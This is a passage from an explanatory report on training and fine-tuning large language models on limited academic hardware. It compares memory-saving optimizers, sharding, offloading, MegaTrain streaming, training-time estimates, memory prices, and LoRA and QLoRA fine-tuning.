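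They compared the optimizers by training Llama-type models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. The usual score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On the billion-parameter model, LoRA-Pre reached 13.53, against 15.56 for Adam and 15.64 for GaLore. On a smaller model, LoRA-Pre with 16 directions matched GaLore with 256.

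GaLore did poorly when Wang and colleagues combined it with Muon, a newer optimizer that keeps only the momentum and reshapes each matrix update as a whole. As a lower bound, they also ran Muon with no momentum, which stores nothing between steps. GaLore did worse than this lower bound at all three model sizes they tried. At 350 million parameters, it scored 19.24 against 17.33, where lower is better, so its compressed momentum used memory and made the model worse. LoRA-Pre scored 16.97, which beat the lower bound but not full Muon at 16.17. Wang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method in a setting it wasn't designed for, so the result is weak evidence about GaLore with Adam, but it shows that a method for compressing one optimizer may fail with another.

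### Simplifying or folding the averages

Glentis and colleagues started from plain SGD and added as little as possible until it worked. They first tried several ways to rescale the gradient that need no stored data. Dividing each column of the gradient matrix by its length took little compute and worked fairly well, with a perplexity of 28.85 on the 130-million-parameter model, compared with 23.13 for Adam.

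Glentis and colleagues then found that the last layer had the noisiest gradients. This layer scores every token in the vocabulary and has one column per token. Common tokens such as "the" get far larger gradients than rare ones, which may be why rescaling the columns helps so much. Adding momentum to this layer alone lowered the perplexity to 22.57, slightly better than Adam. They call the resulting method SCALE.

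The last layer is a small part of a large model, so SCALE needs only 2 percent more memory than SGD for a model with 7 billion parameters. The estimated totals are 13.7 gigabytes for SCALE, 16.1 for APOLLO and 40.4 for Adam. These figures assume two bytes per number and include only the parameters and the optimizer state. If the GPU also holds a full gradient at the same precision, each total rises by 13.5 gigabytes. SCALE then needs about 27 gigabytes, too much for a 24-gigabyte gaming card, and its saving over Adam shrinks from two-thirds to a half.

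FOAM (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps both of Adam's averages, m and v, but shares them among neighbouring parameters. It replaces each block of neighbouring gradient values with their mean and updates m and v only for the means. With blocks of four, the optimizer state shrinks to a quarter of Adam's. To update the parameters, FOAM copies each average back to all four positions.

Averaging alone would give the four parameters identical updates, so FOAM adds back what the averaging removed. If four neighbouring gradient values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their mean is 2 and the residuals are 2, 0, −1 and −1. FOAM adds the residuals to the copied momentum and their squares to the copied variance. The residuals come from the current gradient, so the GPU can discard them after each step. In tests on two small models, leaving out the residuals slowed training and raised the final perplexity.

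Wen and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on C4. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with FOAM reached a perplexity of 11.13 after 19.7 billion tokens, compared with 12.63 for APOLLO and 13.23 for a version of Adam with one-byte averages. They also fine-tuned existing models on a single A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary Adam ran out of memory on a 7-billion-parameter model, while FOAM completed the run, and the resulting model scored 73.0 percent on a broad knowledge test. On a 3-billion-parameter model, where both optimizers fit in memory, the scores were 55.3 percent with FOAM and 55.5 percent with Adam.

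Wen and colleagues also measured memory use during training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they estimated that the smallest version of FOAM would cut memory from 8.0 to 3.2 gigabytes, or by 60 percent. The GPUs actually used 20.6 gigabytes with Adam and 16.0 with FOAM, a cut of 22 percent. The saving in gigabytes was close to the estimate, but the percentage was much smaller because the estimate, as is usual, left out most of what was in memory.

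### Updating a few layers at a time

LISA, another method from 2024, updates only part of the model at a time. It always trains the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the last layer. It also picks a few of the layers in between at random, trains them with AdamW for a while, and then picks again. The other layers are frozen, so they need no gradients or optimizer state.

*Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant that works through all the middle layers before it repeats any. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training 2 of the 32 middle layers at a time cut total memory use from 64.9 gigabytes to 19.6, which fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. GaLore needed 31.2 gigabytes in the same test because it compresses only the averages and still holds the whole gradient, which took 12.6 gigabytes, compared with 1.2 for the variant's gradients.

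That test measured only memory. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy on much smaller models, and the results depended on whether the model had already been trained. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on eight language tasks. It averaged 86.6 with AdamW on all layers, 85.8 with LISA and 86.2 with their variant. On one of the tasks, training a single layer at a time gave scores of 58 to 60, while training six gave 62 to 65, about the same as AdamW on the whole model.

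However, when Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, from scratch with half of its parameter blocks frozen in each pass through the data, its accuracy fell from 69.1 percent to 65.3. It fell to 64.1 percent when they chose the blocks at random each time. A likely reason is that each parameter received only half as many updates. A model that already works needs only small adjustments and can do without some of them, but a model that starts from random values needs far more updates. LISA therefore looks much more useful for fine-tuning than for pre-training.

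### How good is the evidence?

Each of these comparisons comes from a group proposing one of the competing optimizers. But three of the groups trained nearly the same Llama-type model, with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same collection of text, so readers can check their results against one another.

| Final perplexity (lower is better) | SCALE tests, 20 billion tokens | FOAM tests, 13.1 billion tokens | LoRA-Pre tests, 13.1 billion tokens |
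|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 15.79 | 14.51 | 15.56 |
| Stabilised Adam | 13.30 | not tested | not tested |
| Muon | 13.67 | 14.28 | 13.41 |
| GaLore | 15.05 | 15.66 | 15.64 |
| APOLLO | 14.28 | 14.20 | not tested |
| The group's own method | 13.49 | 13.13 | 13.53 |

GaLore's score is almost identical in the FOAM and LoRA-Pre tests, but Adam's differs by a full point, so GaLore roughly matches Adam in one paper and scores clearly below it in the other. Both groups searched for a good learning rate, so it isn't obvious why their Adam results differ. The gap between the Adam results is larger than many of the improvements these papers report.

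The SCALE tests include a stabilised Adam, which resets its momentum at times and clips sudden spikes in the gradient. It uses the same amount of memory as ordinary Adam but lowers perplexity from 15.79 to 13.30. SCALE does far better than ordinary Adam and slightly worse than the stabilised version. SCALE still saves most of the memory that optimizer state takes up, which is worth a small loss in quality, but it doesn't seem to produce better models than stabilised Adam.

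Wen and colleagues offer an explanation for why a surprising number of memory-efficient optimizers beat Adam. These optimizers usually handle only the main layers and leave the rest to ordinary Adam, with a different learning rate for each part. Adam also learns faster with separate learning rates. When Wen and colleagues gave Adam the same rates as FOAM, the two did equally well, so FOAM's advantage had come from the learning rates, and folding the averages had neither helped nor hurt performance.

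The number format may have put Adam at a further disadvantage. These tests run in BF16, and Liang and colleagues point out that Adam loses small updates when its master weights take only two bytes each. Optimizers that use larger learning rates, as many of the cheap ones do, would lose fewer. Liang and colleagues also note that optimizer rankings can change with the length of training, the amount of text per parameter and how researchers tune each optimizer.

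The obvious remedy is to test at larger scale, but that takes compute. Glentis and colleagues write that computational constraints limited them to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, they could run SCALE and Muon only once each, on eight H200s for 19.7 billion tokens. SCALE did slightly better, at 12.59 against 12.72, but the gap is too small to show which optimizer is better from single runs. The 100-billion-token run used 16 H200s and tested only SCALE, so it shows that training stays stable for that long but not how SCALE compares with Adam. Wen and colleagues also stopped at 7 billion parameters and say that larger models often need more than 100 high-memory GPUs. Academic groups can develop optimizers that use less memory, but they can't easily show that these work at the sizes where companies train.

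### The arithmetic stays the same

Almost all of the arithmetic in training happens in the forward and backward passes, which most memory-efficient optimizers don't change. When Glentis and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on four H100s, Adam processed 45,019 tokens per second, SCALE 44,728, APOLLO 44,193, and GaLore, which computes SVDs, 41,267.

LISA is a partial exception. For each layer, the backward pass normally computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs, and on the layer's own parameters. A frozen layer needs only the first calculation, so LISA can skip up to a third of all operations. But with 2 of 32 middle layers active at a time, each middle layer learns from only one step in sixteen on average.

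An optimizer could also save compute by reaching the same quality with fewer tokens. Wen and colleagues report that FOAM needs about half as many steps as Adam. But Adam learned as fast as FOAM when the learning rates matched, and changing the learning rates does not affect memory use.

Their run with 7 billion parameters took 270 hours on four H100s, compared with 286 hours for Adam with one-byte averages. The run covered 19.7 billion tokens, about a tenth of the 200 billion that EleutherAI gives as the minimum for pre-training. At the same speed, training on 200 billion tokens would take about 114 days.

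## Can a model too large for the GPU be trained, and how long does it take?

Activation checkpointing, sharding and offloading reduce the memory needed on each GPU. Unlike memory-saving optimizers, they do not change the update rule or the number formats, so apart from rounding they should produce the same model as ordinary training. Checkpointing recomputes activations instead of storing them all. Sharding divides the parameters, gradients and optimizer state among several GPUs, and offloading keeps parameters or optimizer state in the computer's ordinary memory. Researchers can combine these methods, but each one adds time.

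### Recomputing activations

In ordinary training, the GPU keeps every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. With activation checkpointing, it keeps only every Kth layer's activations. These stored activations are called checkpoints, but they are unrelated to the saved copies of a model that share the name.

The backward pass then works through the model in blocks. The GPU starts from the last checkpoint and reruns the forward pass through the K layers after it, this time keeping their activations. It runs the backward pass through those layers, frees their activations and moves to the previous checkpoint.

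If each layer's activations count as one unit of memory, a model with L layers needs L units in ordinary training. With a checkpoint every K layers, it needs about L/K units for the checkpoints and K for the block in progress. That sum is smallest when K is the square root of L. A model with 48 layers and a checkpoint at every seventh layer needs about 14 units instead of 48.

In return, almost every layer runs forward twice, which adds up to a third more arithmetic.

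### Dividing the model among GPUs

Labs usually spread training over several GPUs by giving each one a complete copy of the model. Each GPU processes its own share of the batch, and the GPUs then combine their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Four GPUs therefore store four identical copies of the parameters and optimizer state.

Sharding removes the duplicates. Each GPU permanently holds only its own part and copies the rest from the other GPUs when it needs it. The best-known version is Microsoft's ZeRO, and Khandelwal and colleagues describe its three stages. The first divides the optimizer state, the second also divides the gradients, and the third divides the parameters as well. On four GPUs, the stages use the following amounts of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes each.

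| What the four GPUs divide | Memory on each GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 GB |
| Optimizer state | 70 GB |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 49 GB |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 28 GB |

Activations and short-lived copies come on top of these figures.

Sharding slows training because the GPUs must exchange data. At the third stage, each layer's parameters must reach every GPU before that layer can run, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. The slowdown depends on how fast the GPUs can communicate. In the survey of academic hardware, 70 percent of respondents had direct connections between their GPUs, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Sharding doesn't help a researcher with a single GPU, because it works by dividing the model among several.

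### Moving data to ordinary memory

Offloading works on a single GPU and uses host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the computer's main processor (the CPU). Host memory is larger and cheaper than GPU memory, but the GPU's access to it is much slower. According to Yuan and colleagues, an H200 reads its own memory at 4.8 terabytes per second. PCIe, the usual link between a GPU and the rest of the computer, carries about 26 gigabytes per second in its fourth generation, nearly 200 times less.

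A good offloading system therefore sends as little as possible over the link. The optimizer state is the obvious thing to move off the GPU, because the forward and backward passes don't use it. For a model with 14 billion parameters, Adam's two averages take up 112 gigabytes. Copying them to the GPU and back for each update would take almost nine seconds.

ZeRO-Offload avoids moving Adam's averages to the GPU by updating the parameters on the CPU. The GPU sends out the gradients and receives the new parameters. In a two-byte format, each transfer is 28 gigabytes, and the two together take about two seconds. A CPU is far slower than a GPU at arithmetic, but Adam's update needs little arithmetic per parameter. Most of the work is reading and writing memory, and the averages are already in the CPU's memory.

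### What the methods gain in practice

Khandelwal and colleagues benchmarked these trade-offs on academic hardware. They tested five sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, two other language models and two image models. They used one, two, four and eight GPUs of four types, from the RTX 3090 to the H100.

For each pairing, Khandelwal and colleagues' software finds the largest batch that fits in memory. If the original batch doesn't fit, it uses gradient accumulation. It then times three forward and backward passes and three updates, and scales the result to the number of steps in the model's original recipe. They tested nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours.

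The experiments used random tokens instead of text and stopped before any model was fully trained, so the training times are estimates. A real run would take somewhat longer because it also has to load data and save its progress. The estimates are still much more accurate than a calculation from the manufacturer's specifications, which underestimated the time for ordinary, untuned training by a factor of about six.

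Their best-known result is that training Pythia-1B on four A100s would take 18 days with the best combination of methods, compared with 41 days with default settings. The 18-day run would use 72 GPU-days, while Pythia's developers used 192 (64 GPUs for three days).

Most of this improvement probably came from faster computation rather than from saving memory. The best settings also include what Khandelwal and colleagues call "free-lunch" methods, which make the same calculations run faster. The software compiles the model into code tuned for the GPU, uses hand-optimised routines for the slowest parts, and rounds some intermediate numbers more coarsely. On a single A100, the training time for Pythia-1B fell from 160 days to 72. Every memory-saving method slowed Pythia training on one GPU, so the free-lunch methods must account for the whole 2.2-fold improvement. On four A100s the improvement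 was 2.3-fold, so memory saving can explain very little of it.

Saving memory mattered much more for whether a run was possible. Five Pythia models and four GPU types make 20 pairings. With default settings, nine of these ran out of memory even on eight GPUs: the two largest models on every GPU type, and Pythia-1B on the RTX 3090. With the best settings and at least two GPUs, all 20 ran.

| Days to pre-train, best settings | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
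|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B on RTX 3090 | 370 | 109 | 77 | 30 |
| Pythia-1B on A100 | 72 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B on RTX 3090 | does not fit | 7,157 | 1,769 | 1,250 |
| Pythia-6.9B on A100 | does not fit | 488 | 170 | 77 |

Doubling the number of A100s halves the training time for Pythia-1B, as expected. Pythia-6.9B speeds up by more than that. Training it is nearly three times faster on four A100s than on two, and four times faster on four RTX 3090s than on two. Additional GPUs provide more memory as well as more compute, and for a model that barely fits, the memory matters more.

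Checkpointing and sharding can speed up training by freeing enough memory for a larger batch. A GPU performs thousands of calculations in parallel, and a tiny batch leaves many of its units idle. Some steps, such as fetching sharded parameters from the other GPUs, also take the same time whatever the batch size, so processing eight texts per pass instead of one cuts that time per text to an eighth. These gains can outweigh the time spent on recomputation and copying.

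However, this happens only with the right combination of memory-saving methods. On average, the best combination trained Pythia models 2.3 times as fast as the median one and 4.7 times as fast as the worst. The median was 1.7 times slower than using none. So a researcher who switches on a few plausible methods without testing them will more often lose time than gain it. Testing them all takes a few hours for each model and machine.

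Pythia-6.9B failed to train on any single GPU, including an H100 with 80 gigabytes. This may have been due more to host memory than to the GPU. Khandelwal and colleagues allotted 64 gigabytes of host memory per GPU, but the model's parameters and optimizer state take about 83 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter. Training worked with two GPUs, which came with 128 gigabytes of host memory. One GPU with more host memory might also have worked.

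Memory-saving optimizers, which the benchmark left out, would help most on cards like the RTX 3090, where the model barely fits and batches are small. They would help little on eight A100s, where training Pythia-6.9B still takes 77 days because of the amount of computation required. The best-equipped academics in the survey could use eight GPUs for days rather than months.

### Paying for speed

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared costs, using hardware prices from September 2024. Four H100s ($130,000) and eight A100s ($160,000) both train Pythia-1B in eight or nine days. If the purchase price is spread over an assumed five-year life, one run costs about $600 on the H100s and $800 on the A100s, so the newer H100s are the better purchase even though they have half the total memory. Two H100s also match the training time of four A100s for about $25,000 less.

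By the same calculation, the hardware cost per run for a desktop computer with two RTX 3090 gaming cards is only about $245. Electricity would add to that, but at these prices the gaming cards train the model more cheaply than the data-centre GPUs. In five years, though, the desktop could finish only 16 runs, against about 228 for the four H100s.

### One layer at a time

The benchmark added offloading to ordinary training, with the GPU still holding the model while it worked. MegaTrain, which Yuan and colleagues released in April 2026, instead keeps everything that must last from one step to the next in host memory, and the GPU holds only the layers it is working on. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) had presented most of this design two months earlier, with the same structure and largely the same measurements. Since both papers come from one group, the second doesn't independently confirm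 the first.

In the forward pass, MegaTrain copies the first layer's parameters to the GPU, runs the layer, and deletes the copy. While that layer runs, MegaTrain loads the next layer's parameters into a second GPU buffer. The GPU stores activation checkpoints every few layers.

In the backward pass, MegaTrain processes one block at a time. It copies the block's parameters to the GPU to recompute the activations, then copies them again in reverse order to compute the gradients. Each layer's gradient moves to host memory as soon as it is ready, and the CPU applies Adam while the GPU continues with the next layer.

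Training is much faster when copying and computing overlap. When Yuan and colleagues removed the second buffer, speed fell from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second because the GPU had to wait for each layer to be copied.

With this design, the GPU memory a model needs depends on its widest layer instead of its total size. Yuan and colleagues extended a model from 28 layers to 180, increasing it from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters. The GPU memory set aside for it stayed at 3.83 gigabytes, and speed fell by only a fifth. But making the layers five times as wide raised that memory to 53.6 gigabytes.

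Large batches make streaming practical by spreading the time spent copying parameters over more data. A 14-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes in BF16. In the test machine, which had an RTX 3090, the link carried at most 16 gigabytes per second, so copying the whole model takes at least 1.75 seconds. Each training step copies it to the GPU three times, for the forward pass, the recomputation and the backward pass, which takes at least 5.25 seconds in total.

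The batch in this test was three texts of 8,192 tokens each. Processing it took about 72 seconds, so the copying could easily finish in the background. A batch with one text of 1,024 tokens would need only about three seconds of computation, and the GPU would be idle for much of the step while it waited for the copying. *Horizon-LM* states the rule that copying a layer's parameters must take no longer than computing the neighbouring layer.

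### What MegaTrain has shown

On a single A100 with 600 gigabytes of host memory, MegaTrain trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 122 trillion operations per second, compared with 10 trillion for ZeRO-3 with offloading and 15 trillion for Gemini, another offloading system. At 32 billion parameters, the other two ran out of memory, while MegaTrain reached 114 trillion. Yuan and colleagues set up the competing systems themselves, following the developers' recommendations, so a specialist might have gotten better results from them.

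MegaTrain's lead was much smaller on a GH200, an Nvidia chip that joins a CPU and a GPU with a link of 900 gigabytes per second. There, it was 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO-3 at 14 billion parameters. In a test with very small models on the same chip, a rival system ran at 501 trillion operations per second and MegaTrain at 406 trillion. Streaming helps only when the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory.

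The largest model in these tests was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. It ran on one H200 with 141 gigabytes of GPU memory and 1.5 terabytes of host memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, it would need 1.44 terabytes, so it only just fitted. The model uses a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its parts. Training still has to store all the parameters but needs far fewer operations per token than it would for an ordinary model of the same size. The test therefore shows that the memory limit on model size is now much higher, but not that one GPU could train an ordinary 120-billion-parameter model in a reasonable time.

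Yuan and colleagues checked the quality of the trained models only at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and only for fine-tuning. They trained on about 276,500 maths problems and tested on 118,500 others. At 7 billion parameters, their system raised accuracy from 33.5 percent before training to 89.0 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for both ZeRO-3 and ordinary training on the GPU. At 14 billion, it reached 92.5 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for ZeRO-3. With that many test problems, chance can produce differences of about 0.1 points, so the systems did equally well.

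The accuracy figures are probably too high for all the systems. Yuan and colleagues randomly split MetaMathQA, a collection built by rewriting problems from older sets, into training and test problems, so some test problems are likely to be reworded versions of training problems. This doesn't matter for a comparison between systems, but it makes 92.5 percent a poor measure of how well the model does maths.

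A more serious question is whether the parameters are stored precisely enough to register small updates. The paper's subtitle promises full-precision training, but only two of its 12 bytes per parameter hold the parameter itself, which leaves no room for a four-byte master weight. In *Horizon-LM* too, the CPU applies Adam to parameters in BF16. The example settings that Yuan and colleagues publish with their code use a learning rate of 0.00001, so a typical update is about that size or smaller. BF16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding would erase such an update to a parameter of that size. The fine-tuning results suggest that this did little harm on maths problems, perhaps because enough parameters were small enough to change. Yuan and colleagues did not test pre-training, where a model learns everything through such updates.

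### How much ordinary memory it takes

If host memory is the new limit, researchers need to know how much a model requires, but the published figures differ. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model needs 168 gigabytes. Yuan and colleagues report 103.7 gigabytes in the RTX 3090 test, or about 7.4 bytes per parameter. That can't be the full amount, because Adam's averages alone take 8 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, in the format the paper describes.

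Three other measurements from the same group are more consistent, at a little over 10 bytes per parameter. On the GH200, a model with 14.1 billion parameters used 145 gigabytes. The code's documentation lists 327 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model and 275 for one with 27 billion. These figures would make sense if the system stores two bytes for the parameter and eight for the averages, and frees each gradient once the CPU has used it. The lower figure may come from a measurement taken before the optimizer had filled its memory, but the paper doesn't explain it.

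About 145 gigabytes is therefore a safer estimate than 104 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The test machine had 251 gigabytes, enough for either. But anyone who bought 128 gigabytes based on the published figure would probably run out.

Host memory was cheap when these methods first appeared, but it no longer is. Counterpoint Research's *memory price tracker january 2026* (2026) put the contract price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module, the standard part for servers, at $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and $450 in the fourth. A later note from Counterpoint Research (2026) gave $927 for the end of March 2026 and forecast about $1,500 for the third quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce expected ordinary memory prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter.

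If both forecasts held, a module would cost about $1,650 to $1,725 in late 2026. The 24 modules needed for the 1.5 terabytes in the 120-billion-parameter test would cost around $40,000, compared with about $6,000 in the summer of 2025.

Large buyers get contract prices, and a university lab may pay more. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found a third-party seller offering 512 gigabytes of server memory for $23,811. A similar set had once cost $4,200. Three sets at the higher price would cost about $71,000. At either the contract price or the third-party price, the memory would cost more than the $30,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues listed for an H100 in 2024.

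Revenue and shipment figures also support the scale of the increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from this kind of memory rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4 percent, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. TrendForce expects further but smaller increases through the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

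Prices have risen even more at the cheap end of the market. Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 parts list includes 128 gigabytes of DDR4, the previous generation of memory, for $253. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* gives $3,399 for 128 gigabytes of DDR5. A new desktop with 256 gigabytes, the obvious size for training a 14-billion-parameter model, would need about $6,800 of memory alongside a graphics card that cost $1,300 in 2024. DDR4 is cheaper, and the machine in the RTX 3090 test used it. Labs that already own servers with plenty of memory can use MegaTrain at no extra cost, but for others, it is no longer a cheap alternative to a larger GPU.

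Solid-state drives are even cheaper, at about ten cents per gigabyte by Yuan and colleagues' estimate, but they are slower, at 5 to 14 gigabytes per second. Ratel, a 2025 system, uses them to fine-tune models with 100 billion parameters on a consumer GPU. When Yuan and colleagues ran Ratel on a GH200, it reached only 2 to 11 trillion operations per second, against more than 250 for MegaTrain. They suspect that the drives were the bottleneck. The gap may be smaller in normal use, since they were testing a competing system on hardware it wasn't designed for.

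### From tokens per second to years

Once a model fits, the length of a run follows from a simple division. If a machine processes r tokens per second and the training text has D tokens, the run takes

T = D / r

The rate r depends on the model's size as well as the hardware. Training a model with P parameters takes 6P operations per token, so a machine that completes S operations per second on that model processes about S / (6P) tokens per second.

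MegaTrain trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the RTX 3090 at 341 tokens per second. By the formula, this speed requires about 29 trillion operations per second, which is close to the 30 trillion that Yuan and colleagues report and about a fifth of the card's theoretical peak.

At 341 tokens per second, fine-tuning this model on 100 million tokens (100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each) would take about 293,000 seconds, or 3.4 days.

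A common rule of thumb for pre-training a model from scratch is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the same model, that is 280 billion tokens, 2,800 times as many as for fine-tuning. The memory requirement and speed are the same as for fine-tuning, and the run would take 821 million seconds, or about 26 years.

Both figures hold only if the card keeps up its measured speed day and night, the texts fill the 8,192-token slots without padding, one pass through the data is enough, and the first attempt works. The run would take longer if any of these conditions failed, and the figures also leave out the time for loading data, testing the model along the way and restarting after a crash.

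The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter is the least certain, but the resulting 280 billion tokens is not excessive. EleutherAI advises training any model on at least 200 billion tokens. Pythia used about 300 billion for every model size, and Khandelwal and colleagues point out that OLMo-1B, a more recent open model, used about ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B.

Better hardware shortens the run considerably. The next table uses speeds from the MegaTrain tests on a model of the same size. For the A100 and the GH200, the token rates are approximate, converted from operations per second with the formula above.

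| One GPU, 14 billion parameters | Tokens per second | Fine-tuning, 100 million tokens | Pre-training, 280 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 341 | 3.4 days | 26 years |
| A6000 | 641 | 1.8 days | 14 years |
| A100 | about 1,450 | 19 hours | 6 years |
| GH200 | about 3,140 | 9 hours | 3 years |

Fine-tuning is practical on any one of these GPUs, but pre-training is not. Assuming perfect scaling, pre-training the model would take 26 RTX 3090s for a year or about 104 for three months. MegaTrain doesn't yet run on more than one GPU, and a lab with 104 cards would have little need for it because it could shard the model across them.

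Smaller models are another way out, and under the 20-token rule they help more than one might expect. Both the number of tokens and the operations per token grow with the number of parameters, so the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × 20P = 120P²

and half the parameters need a quarter of the arithmetic. On the RTX 3090, MegaTrain processed 768 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,792 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Pre-training these on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5.8 years and about 13 months. With EleutherAI's minimum of 200 billion tokens, even the smaller model would need three and a half years.

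Software has shortened training time somewhat. In the benchmark, the best settings trained Pythia-6.9B at about 485 tokens per second on two RTX 3090s combined. MegaTrain processes 768 tokens per second on a single RTX 3090 with a model of nearly the same size. Streaming therefore seems to make each card about three times as fast, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different models, text lengths and amounts of host memory. At 768 tokens per second, one card would still need more than twelve years to process Pythia's 300 billion tokens.

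Fine-tuning can also occupy a single card for weeks when an experiment needs several runs. Comparing two training methods on the 14-billion-parameter model, with three runs of each to see how much results vary by chance, would take about 20 days on the RTX 3090.

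## What does fine-tuning make possible on a small budget?

Fine-tuning is cheap partly because it uses far less text than pre-training. Researchers can also save memory by updating only a small share of the model's parameters.

For today's largest models, the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning data is far greater than the 2,800-fold gap calculated earlier for a 14-billion-parameter model. According to *Inkling*, a description of the open-weight model of that name by the hosting company Doubleword, the developer trained the model on more than 45 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) counts about 103 million tokens in MetaMathQA, the set of maths problems used in the MegaTrain tests, and 73 million in a popular set of programming exercises. Inkling's training data was more than 400,000 times as large as either.

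### Training a small correction

The usual way to train fewer parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It leaves each of the model's large matrices W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. B is all zeros when training starts, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

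A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, so the researcher trains 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8 percent of the original count.

Adapter fine-tuning freezes a model's weights and trains only small corrections to them, called adapters, so only the adapters need gradients and optimizer state. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take 14 gigabytes in a two-byte format, and rank-16 adapters add less than one gigabyte, even at 16 bytes per trained number. Ordinary training of the same model with Adam needs 112 gigabytes. Both methods also need memory for activations.

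LoRA also saves some arithmetic because the backward pass can skip the gradient of W, as it does for LISA's frozen layers. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes roughly 3N² multiplications per token. LoRA removes N² of these and adds 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. In the example above, this reduces the total from 50.3 million to 33.9 million, or about two-thirds. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives two-thirds as a general figure.

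Once the adapters are this small, the frozen model takes up most of the memory. *QLoRA* shrinks it by storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Trained parameters usually follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA spaces the 16 values so that each one stands for about the same number of parameters. Every block of 64 parameters shares a scaling constant, which the method also compresses. The GPU converts each matrix back to BF16 just before using it. The adapters stay in BF16, which avoids rounding their small updates to 4 bits.

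| Parameters | Model stored in 4 bits | Full fine-tuning at 12 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 6 GB | 84 GB |
| 13 billion | 10 GB | 156 GB |
| 33 billion | 21 GB | 396 GB |
| 65 billion | 41 GB | 780 GB |

With QLoRA, a 24-gigabyte gaming card can hold a 33-billion-parameter model, but with only about three gigabytes to spare. Batches with unusually long texts can exceed that, so QLoRA moves the optimizer state off the GPU when memory runs out. Fine-tuning the model into a chatbot took less than 12 hours on one consumer card.

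The choice of data mattered more than the amount. Fine-tuning on 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than fine-tuning on 450,000. The QLoRA team judged the chatbots partly by asking GPT-4 to compare their answers, and warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

QLoRA is no longer the only way to fine-tune on one gaming GPU. MegaTrain can update every parameter of a 14-billion-parameter model on such a GPU in a few days, if the computer has enough RAM. The case for LoRA now depends more on whether models learn as well with it as with full fine-tuning.

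### What LoRA gives up

Hu and colleagues found that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched full fine-tuning on GPT-3, and QLoRA matched it too, as long as every layer had an adapter. But *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) points out that early reports of parity often used the same questions to choose the best version of a model and to score it, and rarely tested whether differences were statistically significant.

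Biderman and colleagues ran a much harder test on Llama-2-7B. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after tuning the learning rate for each. They did this for ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and for continued pre-training, in which the model trains on more text, up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. The table gives the best scores, in percent, on standard tests of programming and school maths.

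| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths questions, 103 million tokens | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Raw code, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3 | 29.3 |

LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on the small datasets but fell behind on the large ones at every rank. It also needed an unusually high rank to match full fine-tuning on programming questions. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 35.8 percent and rank 64 scored 41.7 percent. High ranks take a lot of memory. At rank 256, the adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model contain about 700 million numbers, which take up 11 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. They fit on a 24-gigabyte card beside an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 4 bits, but 11 gigabytes would not fit beside a 33-billion-parameter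 one.

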